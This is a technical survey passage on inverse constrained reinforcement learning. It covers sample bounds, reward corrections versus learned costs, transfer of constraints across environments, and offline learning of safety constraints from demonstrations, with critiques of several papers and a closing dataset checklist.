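A bound that grows with S², or even with S, is of little use when a problem has millions of states. Linear structure doesn't make the feasible reward set efficient to learn, as Lazzati and colleagues showed, but hard constraints may be easier to scale. Suppose that the rewards and transition probabilities are linear in d known features φ(s,a). The expert's action-values are then linear too, so Q(s,a) = φ(s,a)·w for some list w of d numbers. An action is tempting if

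φ(s,a)·w > φ(s,a′)·w

where a′ is the action the expert takes in s. The same d numbers therefore identify the tempting actions in every state. The learner still needs to know what the expert does in each state it wants to classify, and it can still get near-ties wrong. But it could answer questions about individual states as they arise, without first listing the whole set. The published ICRL bounds don't use this structure.

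Imperfect experts are a particular problem when learning costs, because the learner can mistake a single missed opportunity for a prohibition. If the expert in the running example takes the detour because it doesn't know about the shortcut, the learner will still infer that the shortcut is forbidden.

A known limit on the expert's mistakes would help. Suppose that, from every state, the expert follows the hard constraint and earns at most ξ less than the best policy that also follows it. An allowed action can then have a reward advantage of at most ξ, since taking it once and returning to the expert's policy would otherwise beat the best allowed policy. An action with an advantage above ξ must therefore be forbidden, but one with an advantage between 0 and ξ may be either allowed or forbidden. At p = 0.05 the shortcut has an advantage of 0.05, so if the expert may lose up to 0.1, the learner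 cannot tell whether the shortcut is forbidden, however many samples it collects. For actions with advantages above ξ, the number of samples needed depends on the advantage's distance from ξ instead of from zero.

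## Learning a correction to the reward instead of a cost

A learner that knows the reward r can still use IRL. It keeps r and looks for a term Δ(s,a) that makes the expert's policy optimal for r + Δ without any constraint. In the running example the shortcut is worth 0.95 and the detour 0.90, so a correction of −0.06 on the shortcut explains why the expert takes the detour. In their ICLR paper, Yue and colleagues call this inverse reward correction and compare it with ICRL on how many samples each needs and how well each result works in a new environment.

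### Two unknowns that appear only as a product

ICRL algorithms usually nest three problems. The innermost finds the best policy for r − λc, given a cost c and a price λ on each unit of cost. The middle one adjusts λ until that policy stays within the budget. The outermost changes c to make the expert look as good as possible relative to the learner's policy:

max over c, max over λ > 0, min over π of J(π_E, r − λc) − J(π, r − λc)

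Here J(π, f) is the expected total of f under policy π, and π_E is the expert's policy. The cost c and the multiplier λ appear only as the product λc, so halving one and doubling the other changes nothing. Hugessen, Wiltzer and Berseth (2024) prove in *Simplifying Constraint Inference with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that the learner can drop λ and search over c alone if the allowed costs form a convex cone, which here means that any allowed cost stays allowed when multiplied by a non-negative number. This leaves the two nested problems of ordinary IRL. A classifier with outputs between 0 and 1, as in the method of Anwar and colleagues, doesn't meet the condition because it can't express a penalty of 3 without a separate multiplier.

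### Five simulated robots

Hugessen and colleagues tested the simplification on five robots in the MuJoCo physics simulator: an ant, a half-cheetah, a walker, a swimmer and an inverted pendulum. The constraints mostly limit how far the robot may go in one direction. They trained each method for 5 million steps with five random seeds, then scored the last 50 test episodes on feasible reward (the reward earned before the first violation) and the share of episodes with a violation. For each score, they reported the interquartile mean, median, mean and optimality gap, with 95% intervals.

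The main competing method was MECL, an implementation of Anwar and colleagues' ICRL method. The simplest method that learns a correction, IRL-Base, clips the learned penalty to a fixed range. IRL-Plus instead discourages penalties on the expert's data, estimates long-run reward and long-run penalty with separate networks, and periodically resets the last layer of a network.

| Compared with MECL | Feasible reward | Violation rate |
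|---|---|---|
| IRL-Base | Generally higher, not always significantly | Significantly lower on three of the four statistics |
| IRL-Plus | Significantly better on all four | Significantly lower on three of the four |

They also trained on half-cheetah data in which 20%, 50% or 80% of the demonstrations broke the constraint. IRL-Plus earned a higher feasible reward than MECL at all three levels, but the difference was significant only at 20%. Both methods kept violations near zero.

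These results show that a correction learner can compete with ICRL, but they don't isolate the effect of removing λ. The correction learners trained policies with SAC, while MECL used PPO, and ICRL performed poorly when Hugessen and colleagues tried it with SAC. They conclude that IRL isn't strictly better in all cases. They also tested every policy in the environment where it was trained, so the experiments don't show how a learned penalty performs in other environments.

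### How many samples a correction needs

The uniform sampling loop works for corrections too, with a different confidence width. Yue and colleagues use

w(N) = (2γR/(1−γ)) · √( 2·ln(12·SA·N²/δ) / N )

and stop once w(N) is at most (1−γ)ε. Solving for N and leaving out constants from the logarithmic part gives their bound:

n = Õ( 4γ²R²SA / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) )

This is four times the 2021 bound for rewards. Adding a correction between −R and R to a reward between 0 and R can produce a corrected reward as large as 2R, and doubling the value range quadruples the number of samples. Knowing the reward doesn't help, since the learner could subtract it after running IRL.

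For the 7-by-7 grid with γ = 0.9, R = C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the bound is about 6.4×10⁸ samples. With Yue and colleagues' factor of 1/(1−γ)², ICRL would need 100 times as many. But their bound for costs also depends on the advantage gap g, and dividing it by the bound for corrections gives

C²·[R(3+γ)/g + 1 − γ]² / (4R²(1−γ)²)

| Advantage gap g | Bound for costs | Ratio to the bound for corrections |
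|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.4×10¹³ | 38,000 |
| 1 | 2.5×10¹¹ | 400 |
| 10 (the largest possible) | 3.8×10⁹ | 6 |

The costs here follow the 2024 preprint by Yue and colleagues. The ICLR version has an additional factor that makes every ratio 2.43 times larger.

The ratio grows as 1/(1−γ)² only if g stays fixed while γ changes. When g takes its largest possible value, R/(1−γ), the bracket shrinks to (4+γ)(1−γ) and the horizon cancels. With C = R, the ratio is then (4+γ)²/4, which lies between 4 and 6.25 for every γ, so the two bounds have the same order. If the smallest gap instead comes from wasting one step on the way to a single reward, as in the first row of the table, g is at most 1−γ and the ratio grows at least as fast as 1/(1−γ)⁴.

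With a tighter analysis the ranking can even reverse. For a hard constraint without ties and a known expert, the sharper count for costs was 2γ²R²·ln(2SA/δ)/((1−γ)⁴g²) samples per pair. If the number of samples is fixed in advance for corrections as well, their count is

8γ²R²·ln(2SA/δ) / ((1−γ)⁴ε²) samples per pair.

The formula for corrections is the same as the one for costs, except that 8 replaces 2 and ε replaces g. Under these assumptions, learning the costs takes fewer samples whenever g is larger than ε/2. On the grid with g = ε = 0.1, it takes a quarter as many. Those samples are enough to recover the whole set of costs, whereas the count for corrections covers only one correction chosen in advance.

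The two guarantees also differ in what they ensure. Suppose the true p is 0.05 but the learner estimates 0.09. A correction of −0.02 on the shortcut then looks sufficient, since 0.91 − 0.02 is less than 0.90. This correction is within 0.03 of a feasible one, so it meets a tolerance of 0.1. But an agent that plans with the true dynamics gets 0.95 − 0.02 = 0.93 from the shortcut and takes it. An accurate correction may therefore fail to keep the agent off the shortcut, even in the original environment. A larger penalty would leave a margin for such errors.

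### A penalty that stops working

The argument for using more samples to learn a cost is that a reward correction can fail when the environment changes. Yue and colleagues give an example with two paths. The expert takes a safe path that earns 1 over a path that earns 2 but passes through an unsafe state. Adding −1−β to the reward in the unsafe state, for any β > 0, explains this choice. In the target environment, the unsafe path earns β more than before and the safe path β less, so the corrected reward favors the unsafe path, 1 to 1−β.

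| | Unsafe path | Safe path | Agent takes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source, corrected reward | 2 − 1 − β = 1 − β | 1 | Safe path |
| Target, corrected reward | 2 + β − 1 − β = 1 | 1 − β | Unsafe path |

The penalty has to exceed the difference between the paths' rewards, and that difference has grown from 1 to 1 + 2β. A hard constraint on the unsafe state still rules out the path through it, whatever that path's reward.

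An appendix gives a version on a grid of ten cells with γ = 0.7. The goal is worth 10, and the direct route crosses a forbidden cell. From the cell before it, going straight on is worth 4.9 and going around is worth 2.401, so any penalty above 2.499 makes the agent go around. Yue and colleagues use 3. In the target, the goal is worth 20 and four cells become slippery. Going straight on is now worth 9.8 − 3 = 6.8, against 4.046 for going around, so the agent enters the forbidden cell. The doubled reward alone would be enough to cause this, because going around would be worth only 4.802 without the slippery cells. All the values before the penalty scale with the reward at the goal, so a penalty of 3 fails once that reward rises by just over 20%.

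Their general theorem follows the same reasoning. A correction gives the expert's action some margin over the unsafe one. It fails if moving to the new environment raises the value of the unsafe action, relative to the expert's, by more than that margin and the unsafe action also overtakes all the others. Changes in the reward, the dynamics and the expert's later behavior can all contribute to that rise.

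A designer could choose a much larger penalty from the start, but this may not be enough if corrections have to stay between −R and R. One action can lead to a reward of R at every later step, worth up to R/(1−γ) in total, which at γ = 0.9 is ten times the largest penalty allowed on that action. Without a limit, a huge penalty works like a prohibition, and the designer has to decide which actions to penalize. Penalizing everything the expert avoided gives the degenerate answer again, while penalizing only tempting actions requires the signs of the reward advantages, which an ICRL learner uses its samples to find.

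### What the safety lemma covers

Let G be the set of state-action pairs that are tempting in both the source and target environments, relative in each case to an expert who follows the true constraint there. For hard constraints, Yue and colleagues assume that G isn't empty (the overlap assumption) and prove that a feasible cost learned in the source prevents the agent from visiting any pair in G in the target.

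The proof is that any pair in G is tempting in the source, so its learned cost is positive, and a budget of zero rules it out whatever the new rewards are. This requires the estimation error to be small enough that every sign is correct.

On a poster for the paper, Yue and colleagues mark ICRL as safe under hard constraints without qualification, which is more than the lemma supports. One shared pair is enough to satisfy the overlap assumption, and the lemma gives no guarantee for pairs outside G. Suppose the ford in the river example is also forbidden. A minimal cost function leaves this out, so if the goal moves upstream and the ford becomes the quickest route, the agent will use it. The demonstrations contained no information about the ford, so neither more samples nor a switch to corrections would have revealed the danger.

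### Soft constraints transfer less well

With a positive budget, the size of the cost matters as well as its sign, and the guarantee weakens. The total cost of a fixed policy depends on the dynamics but still doesn't depend on the reward, which gives costs an advantage over corrections.

Yue and colleagues tested the first point on one of their gridworlds with a budget of 0.015. They learned a correction and a cost with a reward of 1 at the goal, then raised that reward in steps of 0.2. With the correction, the policies were safe up to a reward of 1.4 and unsafe from 1.6 onwards. With the cost, they stayed safe up to 2, the highest value tried.

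For the second point they return to the ten-cell grid. Leaving out the common discount, the budget is 0.8 and the forbidden cell has a true cost of 1. A learned cost of 0.85 also explains why the expert goes around. In the target, the step into the cell succeeds only 90% of the time. The direct route now has a learned cost of 0.765, which is within the budget, but its true cost is 0.9. The agent takes it and breaks the constraint. (As before, the expert in this example is optimal only among deterministic policies.)

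They also claim that, under soft constraints, a feasible cost prevents every visit to a pair in G if the dynamics stay the same and the expert's old policy is still optimal in the target. The proof uses an agent that follows the expert but sometimes takes the tempting action. The expert already uses the whole budget, so this agent exceeds it. But the proof doesn't rule out an agent that makes up for the extra cost by incurring less in another state, as in the earlier problem with two decisions.

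### When the learned cost is also good for performance

An agent that is allowed to do almost nothing is safe, so Yue and colleagues also ask how much performance the agent loses by using the learned cost. Their optimality theorem assumes that the true constraint is the same in the source and target environments. Under this assumption, the learned cost performs nearly as well as the true one in the target if it already performs well with the target's rewards under the source's dynamics, and if its remaining error is small when multiplied by a measure of how much the dynamics differ.

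That measure is the largest principal angle between the spaces of potential-shaping terms (E − γP)V for the two sets of dynamics. The angle is zero if the dynamics are identical.

The assumptions are strong. Policies must maximise reward plus a bonus for randomness (entropy), and every policy must spend at least a fixed share of its time in every state that has a cost-free action. The second assumption fails in the running example unless runs can also start in the halfway state, because an agent that always takes the shortcut never visits it. The first is difficult to reconcile with hard constraints. With an entropy bonus and a finite penalty on cost, every action has some probability, so the agent sometimes takes forbidden actions.

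The constants are also too large for the theorem to give a useful estimate of the performance loss for a particular pair of environments, though it does show which differences between environments matter. One contains the factor exp(−2R/((1−γ)α)), where α is the weight of the entropy bonus and R here bounds the reward minus the weighted cost. With γ = 0.9 and R = α = 1, that factor is about 2×10⁻⁹. The theorem divides the performance loss measured under the source's dynamics by this factor, and the other constants raise the multiplier on that loss to well over a billion.

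### The transfer experiments

Yue and colleagues ran both methods on four 7-by-7 gridworlds with uniform sampling, γ = 0.7 and three random seeds. In the source environments, moves went astray 5% of the time and reaching the goal gave a reward of 1. In the target environments, moves went astray 10% of the time and the goal rewards were 2, 7, 7 and 15.

In the source, the correction learner approached the expert's reward and cost in fewer iterations. In the targets, its policies entered forbidden cells, while the policies based on learned costs reached costs near zero and rewards near the expert's. This agrees with the two-path example, but the changes in reward were very large. A penalty that just outweighs a goal worth 1 is unlikely to outweigh a goal worth 15. The soft-constraint experiment, in which the reward rose gradually, better shows how fragile corrections are.

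A second test used recorded demonstrations and the half-cheetah robot, with a wall of forbidden positions behind it. The target multiplied all rewards by only 1.1 and added noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to the observations. The correction learner, Hugessen and colleagues' IRL-Base, again reached a violation rate of zero sooner in the source but failed to avoid violations in the target, where the learned cost did better. Because both the rewards and the observations changed, the test can't show which change caused the failure.

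### Turning the penalty back into a constraint

These comparisons add the learned correction to the target's reward. Hugessen and colleagues had already suggested transferring it as a cost function instead. The penalty is a cost times a multiplier, so the planner can find a new multiplier in the new environment. On this basis, they claim that learning with IRL does not reduce transferability.

They are right in the two-path example. The correction of −1−β becomes a cost of 1+β, and a budget of zero then forbids the unsafe path in any environment. The failure came mainly from adding a fixed penalty to a new reward, not from the training method.

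The conversion depends on which correction the learner has found, though. In the running example, a bonus of 0.1 on the detour also makes the expert optimal, and after a change of sign it forbids nothing. Hugessen and colleagues largely avoid this by keeping penalties positive and pushing them towards zero on the expert's data. Suppose the penalties are exactly zero on everything the expert does. The expert is then optimal whenever

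penalty(s,a) ≥ A_r(s,a)

for every action the expert avoids. The shortcut needs a penalty of at least 0.05, while waiting can have any penalty from zero upwards. A penalty of 0.01 on waiting makes no difference as long as it stays a penalty, but as a hard constraint it forbids waiting altogether.

To forbid only what is necessary, the learner has to choose the smallest penalty, which is the reward advantage where that is positive and zero elsewhere. The learner then again needs enough samples to determine the signs of the advantages correctly. With this penalty, a correction learner can match the transferability of ICRL under a hard constraint, but its sample complexity is no longer obviously lower.

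### Constraints that depend on the dynamics

*Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri et al.) raises an objection that applies however the learner represents the constraint. Suppose a driver has to avoid a tree. A car that is too close and too fast will hit it whatever the driver does, so a good driver also avoids every such state. A driver whose constraint is to avoid only the tree therefore behaves the same as one whose constraint is to avoid the backward reachable tube, the set of all states from which a collision is inevitable, and a learner can't tell from demonstrations which constraint the driver has.

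Their theorem that constraint inference recovers the tube exactly assumes an exact learner and an expert who randomises enough to visit every state outside the tube. The learner then forbids every state the expert never visits. If the expert explored less, this rule would give the degenerate answer.

In the experiments, a simulated car has to get past a circular obstacle. An agile version can change its speed and turning rate by up to 1.5 and a sluggish one by up to 0.7. Qadri and colleagues trained on about 200 combinations of start and goal for each car. The constraints they inferred resembled the true tubes, which they computed numerically. The tube is little more than the obstacle itself for the agile car and clearly larger for the sluggish one.

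They use this to work out what happens when one car uses a constraint learned from another. A constraint from a perfectly agile car suits any other car, because it marks only the obstacle. A constraint from a sluggish car makes an agile one too cautious, because it forbids some states the agile car could safely pass through, and it may even leave no permitted route. But every tube contains the obstacle, so a car that manages to stay outside a transferred tube never crashes.

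The minimal costs in ICRL theory lack even this protection, because they need not penalize the failure itself. In the running example, the minimal cost is only on the shortcut, even if the real danger is the dead end. The detour is therefore still allowed in a new environment where it, too, can lead to the dead end.

For soft constraints, we can calculate the mismatch. At p = 0.05, a cost of 1 for being in the dead end adds 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.045 to the expected cost of taking the shortcut. A cost of 0.045 on the shortcut itself gives every policy starting in s₀ the same total, so the two costs differ only by potential shaping. If p rises to 0.09, the first cost adds 0.081 and the second still adds 0.045. An agent whose shortcuts use up exactly its budget under the second cost then incurs a true cost of 1.8 times that budget.

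| Transfer claim | After the objection |
|---|---|
| Under a hard constraint, costs keep the agent off pairs in G | Holds, because G includes only pairs that the target's expert must also avoid |
| Costs withstand changes in the reward better than added penalties do | Holds for actions that already have a cost, if the dynamics stay the same |
| Costs keep the agent away from the underlying danger | Fails if the dynamics open a new way to reach it |
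| Costs lead to near-optimal policies in the target | Holds only for small changes in the dynamics |

The first claim holds because it assumes much of what transferring the cost was meant to find out. Checking whether a pair is in G requires knowing what an expert would avoid in the target. The fourth claim can fail even when nothing becomes more dangerous. With the repaired shortcut (p = 0), for example, an agent with the old cost earns 0.9 instead of 1. The gridworld experiments hardly test any of this, because an agent on a grid can almost always turn away at the last moment, like the agile car.

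Qadri and colleagues suggest learning a constraint under each of several dynamics and keeping only the states that every learned constraint forbids. The tubes vary with the dynamics but all contain the failure states, so their intersection should be close to the true constraint. With minimal costs, this method can fail. The shortcut has a cost at p = 0.05, but at p = 0.2 it is no longer worth taking and has none. The intersection is then empty, even though the dead end is just as dangerous.

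The theory of learning from several environments is more developed for rewards than for costs. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Villin, Freihaut and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that chooses the dynamics for each expert demonstration. Demonstrations under one set of dynamics leave part of the reward undetermined, but adding a second, sufficiently different set can resolve the ambiguity. The learner first tries each available set, then picks the one that would be most informative about the parts of the reward it is least certain of. After n rounds, the loss from using the learned reward in any of these environments is of order 1/n up to logarithmic factors, regardless of the number of environments. In the experiments, the method needed up to five times fewer demonstrations than the alternatives. The bound assumes an expert with an entropy bonus,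 a reward that is linear in known features and no constraints. An equivalent result for costs would also have to handle unsafe behavior that the expert has an incentive to choose under some dynamics but not others.

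## When only a fixed set of demonstrations is available

The bounds so far assume that the learner sees an expert action in every state it samples, but a fixed set of demonstrations includes expert actions only for the states the expert visited. Suppose a deterministic expert on the 7-by-7 grid always takes the same 12-move path from one corner to the opposite one, and every move succeeds. The demonstrations then cover 13 cells, and even a million of them would include no expert action for the other 36.

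More recordings do help with states that the expert rarely visits. As in exploration, about 3/q recordings give a 95% chance of seeing a state that appears in a fraction q of trajectories.

### Inner and outer sets

*Offline Inverse RL* works out what a fixed dataset can establish about rewards. The learner has recordings of a deterministic expert and of a second policy that takes every action the expert takes, and perhaps others. The second policy's recordings show where those actions lead.

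The definition of a feasible reward has to change first. Earlier work requires the expert's policy to be optimal from every state, which recordings can't confirm. The new definition requires only that the policy earn the most from the actual starting states. (For costs, the same change would readmit the cost on the dead end in the running example, which the every-state definition excluded.)

Even this weaker requirement cannot be met with partial data, because it depends on where every action leads, including actions that neither policy tried. The learner therefore estimates two sets instead of one. The inner set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under *all* dynamics that match the true ones at every state and action the second policy visits. The outer set contains the rewards that make the expert optimal under *at least one* of these dynamics. The true feasible set lies between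 the two, and no learnable sets bound it more tightly.

Coverage enters the sample bounds through ρ_min, the probability of the rarest combination of state, action and step that a policy ever reaches. The learner needs on the order of ln(1/δ)/ρ_min expert trajectories. This doesn't depend on ε, since one visit reveals a deterministic expert's action. The number of trajectories from the second policy is

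Õ( H³Z·ln(1/δ)·(ln(1/δ) + S)/ε² + ln(1/δ)/ρ_min )

where Z is the number of combinations that policy reaches. Here ε weights errors by how often the second policy visits each pair. If every pair is to count equally, H/ρ_min replaces Z, so 1/ρ_min acts as a coverage coefficient. On the grid, if the second policy reaches everything but the rarest combination occurs in one trajectory in 10,000, this makes the main term about 51 times larger.

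With finite data, the estimated inner set may contain rewards that don't explain the expert. A second algorithm, PIRLO, prevents this by keeping a reward in the inner set only if it explains the expert under all dynamics within a confidence region, and removing one from the outer set only if it does so under none of them. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true set then lies between the two estimates at any sample size, so every candidate reward can be classified as feasible, infeasible or undecided. This guarantee adds a term to the sample complexity bound, of order H⁶/ε² divided by the second policy's probability of reaching the rarest pair on the expert's path.

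If only the expert's demonstrations are available, the inner set is of little use, because a learner restricted to its rewards does little more than imitate the expert. Every reward function in the set assigns the expert's action at least as much immediate reward as any other action in the same state, because an untried action might lead exactly where the expert's action leads, in which case the two differ only in their immediate rewards.

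The construction also works for costs under a hard constraint. Suppose the demonstrations contain only the detour. As far as the learner knows, the shortcut's risk p could be anything, and waiting might lead straight to the goal. Without minimality, the outer set contains every cost that assigns zero to the detour, and the inner set contains those that also forbid both the shortcut and waiting, which is again the degenerate answer. With minimality, the inner set is empty, because the shortcut needs a positive cost for some values of p and zero cost for others.

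Recordings of other travellers can show whether the shortcut is forbidden. If 5 of 100 tries of the shortcut end in the dead end, Hoeffding's inequality gives a 95% interval for p from 0 to about 0.19. That interval contains the tipping point of 0.1, so the shortcut could be either allowed or forbidden. If 50 of 1,000 tries end there, the interval runs from about 0.007 to 0.093. That is entirely below 0.1, so the shortcut must be forbidden. But everyone who took the shortcut then broke the constraint, so such recordings may be rare.

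### Proving that a place is forbidden

A learner that already knows the dynamics can learn about the constraint from the expert's trajectories alone. *Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) studies an expert who minimises a known quantity such as path length. Any trajectory that the dynamics allow and that is shorter than the expert's must break the unknown constraint, or the expert would have taken it.

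A trajectory shorter than the demonstration must break the constraint somewhere, but it is hard to tell where. If it passes through ten unvisited cells, we know only that at least one of the ten is unsafe. The algorithm samples many shorter trajectories, preferably ones that differ from a demonstration in only a few places. It then looks for ways to label the cells "safe" or "unsafe" so that every demonstrated cell is safe and every shorter trajectory contains an unsafe one. A cell is certainly unsafe if every such labeling marks it unsafe.

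On a 5-by-5 grid there are 2²⁵, or about 34 million, possible unsafe sets. The table gives the number that remain.

| Demonstrations | Using demonstrated cells only | Adding shorter trajectories |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 262,144 | 11,648 |
| 2 | 4,096 | 48 |
| 3 | 1,024 | 12 |
| 4 | 256 | 3 |

The last three can't be narrowed down further because they differ in two cells, and no task has a shorter trajectory that passes through only one of those cells. The learner can infer only that at least one of the two cells is unsafe.

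This guarantee is about the constraint itself and holds with certainty, under conditions on the grid and on the thickness of the unsafe region. However, it covers only the region's outer shell. If the agent moves at most Δx per step, only points within Δx of the edge can ever be proven unsafe, because a trajectory that goes deeper also passes through other unsafe points that could explain the violation. For a round obstacle with a radius of 5 metres, the shell is 36% of the area with steps of up to 1 metre and about 4% with steps of up to 10 centimetres. Some parts of the shell may also be impossible to identify. For example, an expert who walks straight along a long wall reveals nothing about it, because no shorter path exists.

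The certified set is therefore too small to use as a safety rule by itself. An agent that avoids only the cells known to be unsafe may still hit the rest of the obstacle.

The certified set shrinks further when experts are imperfect. If a demonstration may be up to 10% longer than the best safe path, only trajectories shorter than about 91% (1/1.1) of the demonstration's length are certain to be unsafe. In an experiment with human drivers, Chou and colleagues treated trajectories below 90% of the demonstrated cost as certainly unsafe and gave those between 90% and 100% a graded probability.

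### Certifying that a policy is safe

Lindner, Chen and colleagues (2024) take the opposite approach in *Learning Safety Constraints from Demonstrations with Unknown Rewards* and certify what is allowed. They assume that several demonstrators share the same constraints but have different rewards, which the learner doesn't know. The demonstrators must be safe but need not be optimal, and the unknown costs must be weighted sums of known features. The learner doesn't need to know the dynamics to build its safe set.

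The algorithm, CoCoRL, describes each demonstrator by the expected discounted total of every feature. Each cost is a weighted sum of these totals, so any weighted average of safe demonstrators is also safe. In the river example, if one villager always takes the upper bridge, another takes each bridge with probability 0.5, and both stay within the budget, then so does anyone who takes the lower bridge with probability at most 0.5 and otherwise the upper one. A probability of 0.6 might also be safe, but the demonstrations are not enough to establish that. CoCoRL does not certify the ford because neither villager used it.

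The first theorem is that every policy in this convex hull of the demonstrators is safe. No larger set has that guarantee without further assumptions. The theorem doesn't recover the true costs. The inequalities that describe the hull may not resemble them at all, and may differ in number from the constraints. The guarantee still holds if the dynamics change. A policy whose feature totals lie in the hull has a permitted cost in any environment with the same cost functions, although such a policy may not exist in a new environment.

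Safety needs only safe demonstrators, but good performance needs enough variety among them. For this part, Lindner and colleagues assume that the demonstrators are optimal and that their rewards are linear and come from the same distribution as the reward in the new task. The best policy for a linear reward is then a corner of the true safe set, so the new task loses nothing if an earlier demonstrator has already shown its corner. With at most f corners, the theorem requires

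k ≥ ln(δ/f) / ln(1 − δ/f)

demonstrators for the best certified policy to match the best safe one with probability at least 1 − δ. For f = 10 and δ = 0.05, that is 1,058.

A direct count gives a much smaller number. If each demonstrator chooses a given corner with probability p, the chance that the new task needs this corner and all k demonstrators missed it is p(1−p)ᵏ, which is less than 1/(ek) for any p. Summing this over all f corners shows that f/(eδ) demonstrators are enough, which is 74 in the same example. The number of corners is a problem for both bounds because it is typically of order n^(d/2) for n constraints and d features, or 100,000 when both are 10. For demonstrators who are only noisily optimal, the bound also grows as exp(βd/(1−γ)), where β measures how close to optimal they are. With β = 1, γ = 0.9 and two features, that factor is about 490 million.

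The learner also has to estimate each demonstrator's totals from recordings. To keep every certified policy within ε of its budgets, the theorem requires d·ln(nk/δ)/(2ε²(1−γ)) trajectories per demonstrator. The power of the effective horizon is too low when there are few features. A total cost can be as high as 1/(1−γ), so Hoeffding's inequality gives

ln(nk/δ) / (2ε²(1−γ)²)

with no factor of d. For three constraints, 200 demonstrators, γ = 0.9, ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, this is about 47,000 trajectories from each demonstrator.

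In practice, far fewer demonstrations were enough. In a simulated four-way intersection, CoCoRL reached high returns with about 200 synthetic demonstrations, and every policy it found in the certified set was safe. When the planner found no policy in that set, the car defaulted to standing still before the intersection. IRL-based methods usually avoided crashes but broke speed limits and kept too little distance from other cars.

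### False constraints where nobody went

Most ICRL methods return a single constraint, so they also have to decide whether states absent from the demonstrations are allowed. Shah, Lisowska and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Objective Constraint Inference using Inverse reinforcement learning*, used a gridworld with impassable water and two kinds of expert, one that preferred grass and one that preferred rocks. The learner inferred both the preferences and the shared constraint from 20 unlabelled trajectories, ten of each kind. It correctly marked the water as constrained, but it also wrongly marked several ordinary cells that neither kind of expert had visited.

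Over 50 repetitions, the method found 95.5% of the forbidden cells on average, but about 13% of the cells it forbade were allowed. False constraints became rarer with more demonstrations. With 20 demonstrations, they became slightly more common as the grid grew from 5 by 5 to 10 by 10. Shah and colleagues measure errors in the constraint but do not prove a guarantee for it.

One cause is the rule for adding a constraint. The algorithm forbids an unvisited cell if doing so raises the average log-likelihood per trajectory by more than a threshold. If a trajectory has probability v of passing through the cell under the model, and none does, the gain is −ln(1−v), however many trajectories there are. For v = 0.5 the gain is 0.69, so at a threshold of 0.5 the algorithm forbids the cell after a single trajectory has missed it, which happens half the time by chance. Twenty trajectories would all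 miss it by chance only about one time in a million, yet the average gain would be the same. Averaging makes the threshold easy to reuse across datasets, but the total gain in log-likelihood would reflect the stronger evidence because it grows with the number of trajectories.

### Testing whether there are enough demonstrations

In *Confidence Aware Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Ganapathi Subramanian, Liu and colleagues (2024) propose a test for practitioners. The practitioner chooses a confidence level, such as 80%, and a target reward for the final policy. The algorithm infers a constraint that is meant to be at least as strict as the true one with that confidence, then trains a policy under it. If the policy falls short of the target, the practitioner collects more demonstrations and repeats the process.

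A neural network compares a trajectory with each expert trajectory and produces fractional votes for and against its being allowed. These votes define a Beta distribution describing the learner's uncertainty about the trajectory's feasibility. At 80% confidence, the algorithm uses the value that the feasibility exceeds with probability 80%. With no votes against, this value is 0.85 for nine votes in favour and 0.98 for 99. More demonstrations can therefore loosen the constraint without lowering the confidence level.

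On a simulated walking robot, with the confidence level set to 80%, the policies broke the constraint in fewer than 20% of trajectories whether the learner had 100, 200 or 300 demonstrations, and reward rose with the number of demonstrations. Raising the target reward from 1,000 to 2,000 in steps of 200 increased the minimum number of demonstrations needed. With 150 demonstrations, raising the confidence level from 30% to 90% reduced both violations and reward. On the Biased Pendulum task, however, violations remained frequent even with 300 demonstrations.

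This is an empirical test of the resulting policy, and Ganapathi Subramanian and colleagues acknowledge that it can't guarantee that the policy obeys the true constraint. The network's votes are not independent observations, so the stated confidence may be wrong. A violation rate below 20% doesn't confirm that confidence either. If every repetition of the experiment produced a slightly loose constraint, and the policy broke the true constraint in 10% of trajectories, the violation rate would be below 20% even though the learned constraint was never strict enough.

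The stopping rule also favours errors in the unsafe direction, because a constraint that is too loose makes the reward target easier to reach and so helps a dataset pass. If the target is higher than the true constraint permits, no dataset should pass, however many demonstrations it contains, so a pass indicates an error. The method also trains its policies in a simulator, so only the demonstrations are fixed.

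### Filling the gaps

Two recent approaches try to learn more from safe demonstrations. One, CF-KKT by Zhang and colleagues, doesn't need the second, possibly unsafe dataset that earlier offline ICRL requires. It fits a model of the dynamics to the expert's transitions, uses the model to generate slightly changed trajectories that would have earned more reward, and treats these as evidence of what is forbidden. It also applies a standard test of optimality, the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions, to the demonstrations. If a small change would raise the reward and the expert doesn't make it, a constraint must be preventing it.

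This works when the dynamics are smooth, as they are for many robots, because what a model learns from one steering angle roughly applies to a slightly different one. It wouldn't work for the shortcut, because the expert's recordings contain nothing from which a model could learn p, so an imagined trip along the shortcut would be a guess. In simulated robot control tasks, CF-KKT recovered constraints better than existing offline methods. Its theoretical analysis covers how errors in the dynamics model affect the recovered constraint when the constraint's mathematical form is known, but it doesn't cover how many demonstrations the learner needs.

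If the expert is still available, it is better to request informative demonstrations. In *Active Constraint Learning in High Dimensions from Demonstrations*, Qiu, Chiu and Chou (2025) let the learner choose where each new demonstration starts and ends. The learner draws several plausible constraints from its current estimate and finds the point on each one's boundary where it is most uncertain. It then picks a start and a goal for which the shortest permitted route should run along the boundary at that point.

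After three iterations with a simulated quadcopter, the learned constraint classified 99.2% of 27,000 test points correctly, compared with 94.2% when the starts and goals were random, so it made about one seventh as many errors. For three constraints on a simpler vehicle, accuracy was between 99.6% and 100%, compared with 94.9% to 99.1%. Qiu and colleagues don't prove that the method recovers the constraint, and the learner has to know the dynamics.

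With a well-chosen request to the expert, a learner can resolve questions that repeating the same demonstrations never will, such as whether the ford in the river example is forbidden. The learner can ask the expert to start further upstream, where the ford is the quickest way across. If the expert wades through, the ford is allowed. If a competent expert who knows about the ford walks to a bridge instead, it is forbidden.

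### A checklist for a dataset

The number of recordings is a poor guide on its own. Before relying on a constraint learned from them, it is worth checking the following:

1. Which states and actions appear in the expert's recordings? Everything else is undecided until other evidence settles it.
2. How much is still missing? If 6 of 200 independent recordings each contain a state found in no other recording, about 3% of further recordings will reach a new state.
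3. For each action the expert avoided, is there data or a trusted model of where it leads? If the interval for its reward advantage includes zero, the data can't show whether it is forbidden.
4. Did any demonstrator have a reason to take that action? If not, request a demonstration from a start or with a goal that provides one.
5. Could the expert simply have missed the opportunity? The action's advantage has to exceed the largest loss that the expert's mistakes could explain.
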